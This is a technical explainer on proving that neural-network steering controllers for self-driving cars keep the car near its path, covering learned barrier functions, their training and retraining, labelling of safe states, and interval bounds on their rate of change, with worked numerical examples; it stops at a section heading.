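# Safety certificates for learned path-tracking controllers in self-driving cars: certified and uncertified regions from neural network robustness analysis

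## Learned steering control and what a safety certificate claims

A path-tracking controller steers a self-driving car along a planned path, and sometimes also controls braking and acceleration. Engineers have traditionally written these controllers as formulas or small optimisation problems. A learned path-tracking controller is instead a neural network, usually trained in simulation. Its behaviour depends on hundreds or thousands of weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them whether the car will stay on the road.

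A safety certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a given controller and model of the car, a car starting in a certain set of states never strays beyond a known distance from the path. For neural networks, such proofs rely on robustness analysis, methods that compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) applied robustness analysis to path tracking in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*. They divided the states along the edge of the safe set into small cells and tried to prove for each cell that the car turns back inwards there. Cells where the proof succeeds are certified. The rest are uncertified, either because the car can leave the safe set there or because the bounds are too loose to rule this out.

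### From a planned path to a steering angle

Driving software commonly plans in three stages, which *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists as route, behaviour and trajectory planning. Route planning picks the roads, behaviour planning decides whether to follow, yield or change lane, and trajectory planning computes the short stretch of path that carries out the decision. Path tracking comes next, and only the actuators (the steering motor, brakes and drivetrain) come after it.

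A planner can attach a time to every point of the path and require the car to reach each point on time. Ravanbakhsh, Aghli and colleagues (2018), in *Path-Following through Control Funnel Functions*, call this trajectory tracking and point out that on a winding, hilly road, a constant-speed timetable forces the car to accelerate up every slope and brake down the other side. Path following drops the timetable and considers only how far the car is from the path, so being late does not count as unsafe.

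The same authors show why a proof about tracking is useful even though it does not cover obstacles. Their planner draws a path that keeps some distance from an obstacle, and their controller is guaranteed to keep the car within a "funnel" around that path. If the funnel, widened by the size of the car, does not touch the obstacle, the car will not hit it. The tracking proof establishes the funnel's width, and the planner uses that width to keep the path far enough from the obstacle. Qin and colleagues address only tracking, and their simulations include no obstacles or overtaking.

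Two numbers describe how well a car is tracking a path. The distance error d is how far the car is from the path, and the heading error θ is the angle between the car's heading and the path's direction. The original Stanley controller, a classical design, measures d at the front axle, while *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) measures it at the rear, so a safe set computed for one convention must be converted before it is used with the other.

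Stanley takes its name from the robot car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. In the version that *Energy-Aware Path Following* uses as a baseline, the desired steering angle is

δ = −θ − arctan( k d / (k_s + v) ) + (a term proportional to the path's curvature)

where v is the speed and k and k_s are constants. The first term cancels the heading error. The second points the wheels back towards the path, more sharply the further off the car is and more gently the faster it goes, and k_s keeps the fraction finite when the car has almost stopped. The last term supplies the steering that a bend needs anyway. The whole controller fits on one line, and control theorists have proved that its errors shrink exponentially, provided the car is slow and its tyres do not slip. Outside those conditions, Qin and colleagues note, its performance degrades.

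Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the formula with an optimisation. Many times a second, a solver uses a model of the car to find the sequence of commands with the best predicted outcome over the next stretch of road, sends the first command to the actuators and starts again. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a study of regaining control of a car through skills learned in racing, uses an MPC baseline that penalises sideways deviation, heading error, speed error and sideways velocity, rewards progress, and respects the track boundary and the limits of tyre friction. The full tyre model on which the study trains its networks takes too long to compute for real-time MPC, so the baseline uses a simpler one with sideways tyre forces only. MPC also needs an accurate model and a good starting guess, and Qin and colleagues add that guaranteeing its safety is hard in strongly nonlinear cases.

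Classical methods also have limitations. Snider (2009), in *Automatic Steering Methods for Autonomous Automobile Path Tracking*, compared the trackers of the time and found that none worked well in all applications. A neural network shifts the heavy computation from driving to training. Training can use a highly detailed simulator because it doesn't have to finish within milliseconds, and the trained network needs only a few matrix multiplications per command. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, cite fast evaluation without online optimisation as the attraction, and their path-tracking controller has only 177 parameters. The network in Qin and colleagues' study is larger, with two layers of 128 nodes, but still tiny by modern AI standards. Faster evaluation doesn't show that learned controllers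 drive better, and *Race to Recovery* does not claim to beat the best MPC designed for drifting. The network also has no equivalent of Stanley's stability proof.

### The car as a set of equations

Any such proof needs a model of the car. Write x for the state, a list of numbers such as d, θ and the speed, and u for the commands. Physics gives the rate of change of the state as x' = f(x, u), where the prime means "per unit time". The controller is a function g that computes the commands from the state, u = g(x). Substituting one into the other gives the closed loop,

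x' = f(x, g(x)),

in which no free input remains. Once the starting state is fixed, so is everything that follows. All the claims below are about this combined system, and a different controller in the same car makes a different closed loop.

The simplest f is the kinematic model, which merges each pair of wheels into one, as on a bicycle, and assumes that the wheels roll exactly where they point. On a straight path,

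d' = v sin θ
θ' = v tan δ / L

where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The first line is the sideways part of the car's velocity, and the second is how fast the car turns for a given steering angle δ. On a circular path of radius r the direction of the path turns too, and the heading error changes only by the difference:

θ' = v tan δ / L − v cos θ / (r − d)

Here d is positive towards the centre of the circle, so r − d is the car's distance from the centre, and the last term is the rate at which the path's direction beside the car changes as the car moves. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use this model with v = 2 m/s, L = 1 m and r = 10 m. To stay on the circle, the car needs a steering angle of just under 6° (tan δ = L/r = 0.1). The steering can reach 40° either way.

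The model leaves out inertia and slip, which matter a great deal at high speed. A car that followed the kinematic equations would have a sideways acceleration of v² tan δ / L. At a speed v of 30 m/s, with a wheelbase L of 2.5 m and a modest steering angle δ of 5°, that is about 31 m/s², three times gravity and far beyond the grip of road tyres. Qin and colleagues call the kinematic model usable only at low speed, yet they ran their kinematic experiment at 30 m/s, so their result for that case describes the equations but hardly applies to a real car.

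The dynamic model puts the missing physics back. The car now has a forward speed v_x, a sideways speed v_y and a yaw rate ω, the rate at which the body spins about its vertical axis. With mass m, yaw inertia I_z, commanded acceleration a, and distances l_f and l_r from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles:

v_x' = a − (F_f sin δ) / m + v_y ω
v_y' = (F_f cos δ + F_r) / m − v_x ω
ω' = (l_f F_f cos δ − l_r F_r) / I_z

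(Qin and colleagues print the wheelbase L in place of I_z in the last line. The inertia is the right divisor, since a torque divided by an inertia gives an angular acceleration.) F_f and F_r are the sideways forces at the front and rear tyres, and they depend on the slip angles, the angles between where each tyre points and where it is actually going:

F_f = −c_f α_f, with α_f = arctan((v_y + l_f ω) / v_x) − δ
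F_r = −c_r α_r, with α_r = arctan((v_y − l_r ω) / v_x)

The constants c_f and c_r are the cornering stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres. When the front wheels turn left, the front slip angle becomes negative and the front tyres push the front of the car to the left. As the car begins to rotate, the rear tyres also develop a slip angle, and their force resists the rotation. Steering therefore changes the heading through tyre forces, with a delay, whereas in the kinematic model it sets the turning rate immediately. On a straight path the errors obey d' = v_x sin θ + v_y cos θ and θ' = ω, so the state has five components (d, θ, v_x, v_y and ω) instead of the kinematic model's three (d, θ and speed).

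The linear law makes tyre force grow in proportion to slip angle without limit, but on a real tyre the force levels off. The error is largest in hard cornering, where safety is hardest to prove. A simulator such as TORCS, an open-source car-racing program, models slipping at high speed more realistically. Qin and colleagues treat it as a black box, so they can put in a state and a command and get the next state out, but have no equations to inspect. They estimate f by dividing the difference between two consecutive states by the time step. They can start the simulated car only in a narrow range of configurations. To say anything about states between the samples, they must assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that nearby states have similar rates of change, with a known limit on the difference. The proof depends more on this assumption as the physics becomes more realistic.

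### Keeping the car inside a set

Suppose the road ends two metres from the path. A car with d below two metres is still on the road, but it is not necessarily safe. For example, a car 1.9 m out, travelling at 20 m/s and pointing 30° away from the path, is moving outwards at 10 m/s and will cross the edge in a hundredth of a second, whatever the network computes.

A forward invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. If the set contains no unsafe states, which are states the car must never reach, then a car that starts in the set stays safe indefinitely. In path tracking, the ideal set is a tube around the path in which the range of tolerable headings depends on the car's distance from the path.

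Checking invariance directly would mean following every trajectory for ever. A barrier function avoids this. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every safe state.
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. L_f B(x) > 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

In this definition, which Qin and colleagues use, safe and unsafe states together fill the whole state space, so the doomed car above counts as unsafe. The states with B = 0 form the safety boundary. The symbol L_f B is the Lie derivative, the rate at which B changes as the closed loop moves:

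L_f B(x) = Σ (∂B/∂x_i) · f_i(x, g(x))

Each term multiplies the slope of B in one direction by the speed of the state in that direction. The slope comes from B and the speed comes from the model and the controller, so both can be computed at any single state without simulation.

The conditions keep the car inside the region where B ≥ 0. To see why, suppose a trajectory starts with B ≥ 0 and later reaches a state with B < 0. Because B changes continuously along the trajectory, there is a last moment at which B = 0 before it turns negative. At that moment, the rate of change of B is L_f B, which is positive by the third condition. B is therefore positive immediately afterwards, which contradicts the choice of moment, so no such trajectory exists.

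A toy case shows the whole thing at work. Take a straight path, a wheelbase of 1 m, d in metres and θ in radians, and the steering law tan δ = −(d + θ). The kinematic model becomes d' = v sin θ and θ' = −v(d + θ). As a barrier function try

B = ½ − d² − dθ − θ²

whose boundary is a tilted ellipse. Working out the Lie derivative and using the fact that d² + dθ + θ² = ½ on the boundary gives

L_f B = v [ ½ + (2d + θ)(θ − sin θ) ]

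On the ellipse, the second term in the bracket is at most about 0.04 in magnitude, so L_f B is at least 0.45v and the third condition holds. The ellipse extends to d = 0.82 m, so a car that starts inside it never gets further than 82 cm from the path, and the steering never needs more than 40°. The argument doesn't depend on speed, so it gives the same guarantee at 2 m/s and at 200 m/s. The proof is correct, but the result is absurd at 200 m/s because the model leaves out inertia.

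The strict inequality in the third condition is slightly stronger than invariance requires. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under this theorem, a set of states with B ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when L_f B ≥ 0 on its boundary, provided the gradient of B (its vector of slopes) is nonzero there. Without the gradient condition, the theorem fails. For example, if a point moves along a line with x' = 1 and B = −x³, L_f B is zero at the boundary x = 0, but the point still leaves the set. For the toy car, the barrier function B = ½ − d² − θ² gives a disc, and L_f B is zero at the two boundary points where the car runs parallel to the path. Nagumo's condition still holds, so the disc is invariant, but a checker that requires a strictly positive rate could never certify those two points.

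In practice it is awkward to find exactly where B = 0 when B is a neural network. Qin and colleagues therefore train with a relaxed form of the third condition that applies at other states too:

L_f B ≥ −γB

where γ is a positive constant. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Inside, B may fall, but only at a rate proportional to its own value, so B at time t is at least B(0)e^(−γt), which shrinks and never reaches zero. The car may approach the boundary and must slow its approach as it gets there. Outside, where B is negative, the right-hand side is positive and B has to rise. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, because noise or modelling errors may push a real system out of the set, and the condition then drives it back. A large γ lets the car come close to the edge quickly, while a small one demands caution early.

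Ames and colleagues mostly study a control version of the condition, which requires only that some command satisfy the inequality at each state. Here the network determines the command, so that command must satisfy the inequality. An invariant set is therefore specific to one controller, which affects how to read one of Qin and colleagues' comparisons. They started simulated cars inside the learned boundary under the neural controller, Stanley and MPC, and the cars left it least often under the neural controller. But they had fitted the boundary to the neural controller's trajectories. Leaving another controller's invariant set is no sign of danger, and Stanley may well have a safe set of a different shape. The experiment is better evidence that the boundary fits the network than that the network is safer than the other controllers.

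### A proof and a test drive

An hour of driving with fifty measurements a second yields 180,000 states, all on a single curve through the state space. A good controller also keeps d and θ close to zero, so hardly any of those states lie near the boundary of the safe set, where the third condition applies. Starting test runs near the boundary helps, but gaps between the runs remain. Training also leaves gaps. Ledesma Martin and Pauli observe that even a perfect training score establishes their conditions only at the sampled states, and that the designer must still verify them over the whole region. Their conditions concern Lyapunov functions, which prove that the car returns to the path, but the same limit applies to barrier functions.

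A certificate covers every state in its set, including those no car has ever visited, but only in the model. A test drive involves real tyres, worn or wet, and a steering motor with its own delay, and the equations leave these out unless someone adds them. A safety claim must therefore include every condition it depends on. The full toy claim is that, under the steering law tan δ = −(d + θ), in the kinematic model with a 1 m wheelbase on a straight path, a car starting from any state with d² + dθ + θ² ≤ ½ stays within 82 cm of the path.

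When a neural network replaces the steering law, and usually another replaces B, nobody can do the algebra by hand. Engineers first state which controller, model and variables the claim covers and which states count as unsafe. They then train a candidate B on simulated driving and compute bounds on L_f B over each cell near the boundary. Qin and colleagues repeat these two steps, adding the states that break the condition to the training data for the next candidate, until the candidates stop improving. Part of the boundary generally still fails the check, and they call the result an almost-barrier function. The engineers map the certified and uncertified parts of the boundary and work out what the map implies for the car, given everything the model left out. They deploy the function only after this analysis, for instance as a monitor that alerts a human driver before the car can reach an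 uncertified stretch.

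## Training a candidate barrier function from simulated driving

A set that is invariant under one controller may not be invariant under another, so Qin and colleagues train the controller first and keep it fixed while they look for a barrier function. They use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which commands bring the most reward. The reward increases when the car reaches its goal and decreases with distance error and heading error. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains one network to choose commands and another to predict the resulting reward, with a bonus for varied behaviour so that the car keeps exploring. The driving network has two layers of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. By the end of training, the car should complete its laps without leaving the track.

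### Labelling states by where the car has been

Fitting a barrier function requires examples of safe and unsafe states. Qin and colleagues start the car at random positions around the centre of the path, let the controller drive, and record every state as a safe example. They use 10,000 such states in the kinematic model and 20,000 each in the dynamic model and TORCS.

A controller that completes its laps supplies no unsafe states, so they generate an equal number around the safe ones:

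1. Draw a batch of candidate states at random from the whole state space.
2. For each candidate, find its k nearest neighbours among the safe states, the unsafe states generated so far and the other candidates.
3. Discard the candidate if most of these neighbours are safe states.
4. Label the remaining candidates unsafe, and repeat with a new batch until there are enough.

In effect, the vote labels a candidate state unsafe roughly where the recorded states are sparser than the random ones, and no step in the procedure tests whether the car would leave the road. The boundary between safe and unsafe labels therefore depends on the batch size and on how far from the path the recorded runs began. It also depends on the units, because the distance between two states combines metres and radians. Unless the axes are rescaled, an error of 0.1 metres counts the same as an error of 0.1 radians (almost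 6°), although only the first is small.

### A loss with three terms

The barrier function B is a separate network with one layer of 256 tanh units, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1, so B has a slope everywhere. Training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly B breaks the barrier conditions on the samples:

Loss = w_s · (mean of φ(−B(x)) over the safe samples)
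+ w_u · (mean of φ(B(x)) over the unsafe samples)
+ w_l · (mean of φ(−L_f B(x) − γB(x)) over the safe samples)

Here φ(z) = max(z, 0), and w_s, w_u and w_l are positive constants that weight the three terms. The first term penalises safe states where B is negative, and the second penalises unsafe states where B is positive. The third penalises safe states where B falls faster than the relaxed condition L_f B ≥ −γB permits. For example, if B is 0.2 at a safe state and falling at 0.5 per second, γ = 1 permits a fall of only 0.2 per second, so the state contributes 0.3 to the average. With γ = 3 the permitted rate is 0.6 per second, and the state contributes nothing.

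The third term uses only safe samples, so the loss does not train B to rise outside the set, where the relaxed condition would bring a car back into it.

To find L_f B without the equations of the car, Qin and colleagues take two consecutive recorded states s and s', a time Δt apart, and estimate

L_f B(s) ≈ (B(s') − B(s)) / Δt

The simulator has already moved the car from s to s' under the controller's command, so the estimate needs only two evaluations of B and also works for TORCS.

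The estimate averages the rate of change of B over the step, so its error grows with speed. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the manual for the competition version of TORCS, gives a step of about 20 ms. Suppose the toy car with tan δ = −(d + θ) and B = ½ − d² − dθ − θ² is on the safety boundary, 0.71 m from the path and parallel to it. At 2 m/s, L_f B is 1 and the 20 ms estimate is 0.98. At 20 m/s, L_f B is 10 and the estimate is 8.2. These estimates are too low, which is the cautious direction. Where the rate of change of B is increasing, the estimate is too high, and a state that slightly violates the condition can pass.

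### What a loss of zero is worth

As printed, the loss used by Qin and colleagues reaches zero for the useless function B = 0, although they write that it does so exactly when the barrier conditions hold. Dividing any B by 100 also cuts the loss a hundredfold without moving the boundary. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) exclude B = 0 by adding margins in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, one of the works on which Qin and colleagues modelled their loss. B must exceed a positive threshold at safe samples and lie below a negative one at unsafe samples, and the rate condition must also hold by a margin.

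Margins also help with the gaps between samples. The quantity q(x) = L_f B(x) + γB(x) must not be negative. Robey and colleagues prove, in a slightly more general setting, that if q changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, q is at least c at every sample, and every state is within c/K of a sample, then q is non-negative everywhere in the region. With c = 0.1 and K = 5, every state must be within 0.02 of a sample. The loss of Qin and colleagues has no margin, so c = 0 and no spacing is close enough for this guarantee. B can dip between two samples that both satisfy the condition while the loss stays at zero.

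Even with a margin, the number of samples needed would grow rapidly with the number of variables. If 100 samples along each axis are enough, two variables need 10,000 and five need 10 billion. Using a margin also requires finding K, which depends on how fast the network's slopes can change, and in 2020 Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound that for a deep network except by sampling again. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), another source for the loss, likewise treats the average over samples as an approximation and adds a verification step. Qin and colleagues do the same and call their loss a heuristic for finding candidates.

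### Two variables out of five

In the kinematic model, the barrier network receives the full state (d, θ and speed). In the dynamic model and in TORCS, it receives only d and θ, although the car's motion also depends on its speeds.

One reason for dropping variables is that the safe set has a complicated shape in the full state space. A fast car has to brake for a sharp corner, so errors that are harmless at one speed are fatal at another, and the recorded states form a highly non-convex set. Qin and colleagues found it very hard to train a network to follow its boundary. Nearest-neighbour labelling makes this harder. In a narrow unsafe gap between two parts of the safe set, most of a candidate unsafe sample's neighbours are safe states, so the procedure discards the sample. The gap ends up with no unsafe samples, and B can be positive across it without increasing the training loss. The other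 reason is that each variable multiplies the number of cells to check.

Even when the barrier function has only two variables, calculating their rates of change requires the missing speeds. For a boundary state (d, θ) that never occurred in a run, Qin and colleagues find the recorded state with the nearest d and θ, combine its other variables with the new d and θ, and simulate one step from that full state. They justify this by saying that the other variables hardly varied in the recordings near the boundary, where both errors are large.

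A small amount of sliding can still make a car move away from the path instead of towards it. On a straight path, a car doing 10 m/s and pointing 3° back towards the path approaches it at about 0.5 m/s if it is not sliding. If it is also sliding outwards at 1 m/s, it moves away at about 0.5 m/s. Both cars have the same d and θ, so a certificate on those two variables does not cover the sliding car unless the nearest recorded car was sliding too. A wet patch that never occurred in the simulator could easily cause such a slide.

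### Retraining on the states that fail

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis is a general method that alternates between a learner and a verifier. As *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes it, the learner proposes a candidate that fits a finite set of examples. The verifier then either proves the candidate correct over the whole domain or returns a counterexample, which is added to the examples for the next attempt. The paper credits the method to Solar-Lezama and colleagues. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) used it to train barrier networks in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*. Their verifier was an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints.

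Qin and colleagues use a looser version, which can end while part of the boundary still fails the check. When they check the boundary cells, they count a state as a counterexample if B changes sign within its cell and L_f B is negative there. They label each counterexample safe or unsafe by another vote among its nearest neighbours, then add the counterexamples to the training data and train a new candidate.

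| Environment | Inputs to B | Retraining rounds | Seconds per round | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | d, θ, speed | 50 | 61.5 | 51 minutes |
| Dynamic | d, θ | 440 | 51.2 | 6.3 hours |
| TORCS | d, θ | 587 | 45.1 | 7.3 hours |

The loop makes a large difference. In the dynamic model, more than half of the first candidate's boundary violated the conditions, while 86.4% of the final candidate's boundary passed. The first candidate came from the same kind of network and the same loss, so this is also good evidence that fitting the original samples does little to show that a candidate meets the conditions.

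A rising pass rate is hard to interpret because relabelling moves the boundary. If the vote labels a counterexample safe, the next candidate must be positive there and satisfy the rate condition. If the vote labels it unsafe, the boundary moves inward past it, and the third term no longer applies to that state. Moving the boundary inward to where the car reliably turns back is legitimate, but the vote can also move it outward, and no road limit prevents this. The pass rate may therefore rise because B describes the same set of states better or because it now describes a different set.

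*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead labels each counterexample by the kind of failure. If B is positive at a state that breaks the safety specification, the state joins the unsafe examples. If B violates the condition on how it changes over time, the state joins the examples on which training enforces that condition. The loop succeeds when a candidate passes everywhere and fails if time runs out first. Qin and colleagues accept a partly failing boundary once their loop stalls. Their rule yields a usable result more often, but a better barrier function may still exist.

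The loop of training and verification can stall even when every component works correctly. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) studies the same kind of loop for a different certificate, which shows that neighbouring trajectories converge. A verifier with a safety margin can reject a valid candidate and return points where the candidate meets the required condition. If the training loss at those points is already zero, retraining has nothing to correct. The same mismatch exists in path tracking, where the loss penalises only negative estimates of q at individual samples, while certification requires a positive lower bound on L_f B over a whole cell. In Preciado's matched tests on polynomial systems, training with the verifier's margin to address this mismatch did not increase the number of certified candidates.

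*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the mismatch by computing the loss from guaranteed bounds over sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier function is valid. The method needs the system's equations, so it can't be used with a black-box simulator like TORCS. Feeding whole failing regions back into training might also help, because isolated counterexamples reveal little about the shape of the failing region, as Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) observe in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*.

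Sometimes the barrier function fails its check because the controller runs the car off the road, and more training of B cannot fix that. Qin and colleagues assume that the controller is already close to safe, because otherwise no almost-barrier function with a small failing part exists and the loop may never converge. However, the boundary of the barrier function shows where the controller needs more training. They tested this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the controller. After 150 updates they trained a barrier function, and from then on they occasionally started training runs from states on its boundary. The controller's learning curve rose above that of ordinary PPO. They measured driving performance but did not report whether a larger part of the boundary passed afterwards. Engineers also have to fit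 and check a new barrier function once the controller is final.

### Labelling from the edge of the road

This procedure labels a state "safe" if it is similar to states the controller visited. If the controller completes its laps, the recorded states are probably safe in the ordinary sense too. The unsafe labels are much less reliable, since a state may be labelled unsafe only because no run happened to pass through it. To some extent this is just caution. Robey and colleagues deliberately place artificial unsafe samples in a layer around the visited states, but they first require the visited region to lie inside a separately specified safe set. Without that requirement, the labels need not correspond to whether the car is in its lane.

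Labelling states by where an expert drove can make a barrier function much less safe. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, compared barrier functions trained on different labels. One method, ROCBF, treated states at the edge of the region visited by an expert driver as unsafe. In a pendulum task, it also mislabelled states in the middle of that region. In a task where a simple constant-speed car had to steer around an obstacle, the car collided in 69.3% of runs on average with ROCBF and 0.3% with a barrier function trained on true safety labels. Part of that gap may come from the data, because the second function also had recordings of unsafe driving. The percentages do not carry over to path tracking, because the barrier functions in these tests corrected a controller's commands and ROCBF finds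 the edge differently from the vote of Qin and colleagues.

A better label starts from the road. Let d_max be the largest distance error at which the whole car is still on the road, and define

h(x) = |d| − d_max

which is positive when the car is off the road. Then start the simulated car at x, let the controller drive and record the largest h that occurs:

V(x) = the maximum of h along the run that starts at x

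If V(x) ≤ 0, the car stays on the road and x is safe. If V(x) > 0, x is unsafe, even if the car starts on the road. For example, the car 1.9 m out that was bound to cross the road's edge starts with h = −0.1, but its V is positive. This construction, applied here to a lane, comes from So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*. They train a network to predict V directly. Because runs are finite, they use the fact that V(x) is the larger of the highest h in the first T seconds and V at the state reached after T seconds. A large enough constant also satisfies that equation, so they start training with a discount that excludes it, then reduce the discount to zero. They stress that the trained network still needs verification before anyone claims safety.

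A state should be labelled safe only if the car keeps some distance from the edge of the road throughout the run, say 30 cm, and unsafe if the car leaves the road. The states in between get no label, so training can put the boundary where the car turns back quickly. Labelling every state with V ≤ 0 as safe would include states with V = 0, from which the car will just touch the edge at some later moment. Until then, V stays at zero along the car's path, so a barrier function equal to −V would have L_f B = 0 there and fail the strict condition. So and colleagues explain that no function can satisfy all the conditions if the safe examples extend too far, and that the certified set is needlessly small if they extend too little.

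This needs one simulation per label, started from a chosen state. The kinematic and dynamic models allow that, but TORCS does not, because a driving program can only ask for a restart of the race, as Loiacono and colleagues explain. TORCS reports the car's distance from the track's centre line as a fraction of the track's width, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018) notes that values beyond 1 or −1 mean the car is off the track. Engineers can therefore label each state in a recorded run with the worst value that occurs from that moment to the end of the run. To collect runs that fail, they could steer randomly until the car is in an awkward position and then hand control back to the network. The labels are valid only from the handover onwards, because V describes what this controller does. Engineers cannot choose the exact state at the handover, so covering the states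 near the boundary would take many runs.

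## Bounding the barrier's rate of change over a whole cell of states

To rule out failures between the sampled states, Qin and colleagues compute, for each box-shaped cell near the safety boundary, a lower bound on L_f B that holds everywhere in the cell. If the bound is positive, they certify the cell.

### From adversarial examples to barrier functions

Robustness analysis began with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network mislabels it. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so researchers looked for ways to prove that a network gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of the original. Suppose a network scores "stop sign" 4 points above the next-best label. If changing every pixel by up to 1% can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, no change of that size alters the label.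 Qin and colleagues adapted their certification step from this work.

The barrier problem has the same form as the classifier problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on applying a leading verifier to control problems, writes this form as proving that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. For the classifier, F is the lead of the correct label and the box contains the altered images. For a barrier function, F is L_f B and the box is a cell of states.

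L_f B also depends on the gradient of B, whereas a classifier's label depends only on its outputs. Methods for bounding gradients already existed because these bounds also limit how much a network's output can change. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how to compute them with interval arithmetic, and *RecurJac* (2018) bounds each entry of the gradient layer by layer. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gets tighter results by replacing interval steps with linear bounds, which a later example explains.

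To bound L_f B over a cell, one finds the range of B's slope with respect to each state variable and the range of that variable's rate of change, multiplies the two ranges, and adds the products for all the variables.

### Interval bounds for a one-layer tanh network

The barrier network of Qin and colleagues has the form

B(x) = Σ_j a_j tanh(z_j) + c, with z_j = w_j · x + b_j

The sum runs over the 256 hidden units. The derivative of tanh z is 1 − tanh² z, so the chain rule gives

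∂B/∂x_i = Σ_j a_j w_ji (1 − tanh² z_j)

Take a cell that contains every state within r of a centre in each variable. The range of ∂B/∂x_i follows in four steps:

1. Find the range of each z_j. It is the value at the centre, plus or minus r times the sum of the absolute weights |w_j1| + … + |w_jn|.
2. Find the range of 1 − tanh² z_j. This slope peaks at 1 where z_j = 0 and falls away on both sides. Its largest value is therefore 1 if the range of z_j contains zero, and otherwise lies at the end nearer zero. Its smallest value lies at the end further from zero.
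3. Multiply the range by a_j w_ji, swapping its two ends if this number is negative.
4. Add all the lower ends to get a lower bound on ∂B/∂x_i, and all the upper ends to get an upper bound.

These ranges are exact for a single unit. The bound becomes loose in the last step, which adds up 256 worst cases as if they could all occur at the same state. A deeper network needs the same calculation at every layer, and the looseness accumulates.

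### A cell worked by hand

A network with two hidden units is small enough to follow. Take a straight path, a speed of 2 m/s, a wheelbase of 1 m and the steering law tan δ = −0.5d − θ. The kinematic model becomes

d' = 2 sin θ
θ' = −d − 2θ

Write s = d + θ, with d in metres and θ in radians, and let

B = tanh(s + 1) − tanh(s − 1) − 0.964

B is zero almost exactly at s = 1 and s = −1, so the safe set is the strip where d + θ lies between −1 and 1. The strip is unbounded, but just beyond d = 1 m or d = −1 m, every heading in it points back towards the path. So if L_f B is positive along the edges of the strip, a car that starts in the strip within a metre of the path stays within a metre of it.

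The table shows the interval calculation for two sizes of cell centred on the boundary state d = 1, θ = 0. B depends only on s, so ∂B/∂d and ∂B/∂θ are equal.

| Quantity | Half-width 0.1 | Half-width 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| s + 1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| s − 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Slope of tanh(s + 1) | 0.048 to 0.104 | 0.022 to 0.216 |
| Slope of tanh(s − 1) | 0.961 to 1 | 0.712 to 1 |
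| ∂B/∂d and ∂B/∂θ | −0.952 to −0.857 | −0.978 to −0.495 |
| d' | −0.200 to 0.200 | −0.591 to 0.591 |
| θ' | −1.3 to −0.7 | −1.9 to −0.1 |
| Lower bound on L_f B | 0.41 | −0.53 |
| True minimum of L_f B | 0.77 | 0.34 |

In the small cell, the product for d is at least −0.952 × 0.200 = −0.19, and the product for θ is at least 0.857 × 0.7 = 0.60. Their sum is therefore at least 0.41, which is positive, so the small cell is certified. In the large cell, the same steps give a lower bound of −0.58 + 0.05 = −0.53. A negative lower bound leaves the cell undecided, because the condition may still hold throughout. Here it does hold, since the sum's true minimum is 0.34, at the corner d = 0.7, θ = −0.3, but the bound is too loose to show this.

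Because the two slopes of B are equal, the exact rate of change is

L_f B = (slope of B) × (2 sin θ − d − 2θ)

For small angles, 2 sin θ and 2θ almost cancel. A car that points further outwards moves away from the path faster but also steers back harder, and the effects on d + θ nearly balance. The interval calculation ignores this connection because it takes the worst value of d' from θ = 0.3 and the worst value of θ' from θ = −0.3, although a car cannot have both angles at once. It also uses −0.978 for the slope of B in one product and −0.495 in the other, although the two slopes are equal at every state. Correcting only the slopes improves the bound from −0.53 to −0.48. Also using the same θ in both terms gives the true minimum, 0.34, so nearly all the looseness comes from θ.

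Smaller cells reduce the damage because the worst cases lie closer together. Cutting the large cell into nine cells of half-width 0.1 gives these lower bounds on L_f B:

| Centre | d = 0.8 | d = 1.0 | d = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.29 | no boundary |
| θ = 0 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| θ = −0.2 | no boundary | 0.35 | 0.60 |

In two of the nine cells, the range of B excludes zero, so those cells contain no part of the boundary and need no check. The other seven either touch the boundary or come so close that the interval bounds on B cannot rule out contact, and all seven are certified.

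### Linear bounds keep shared variables together

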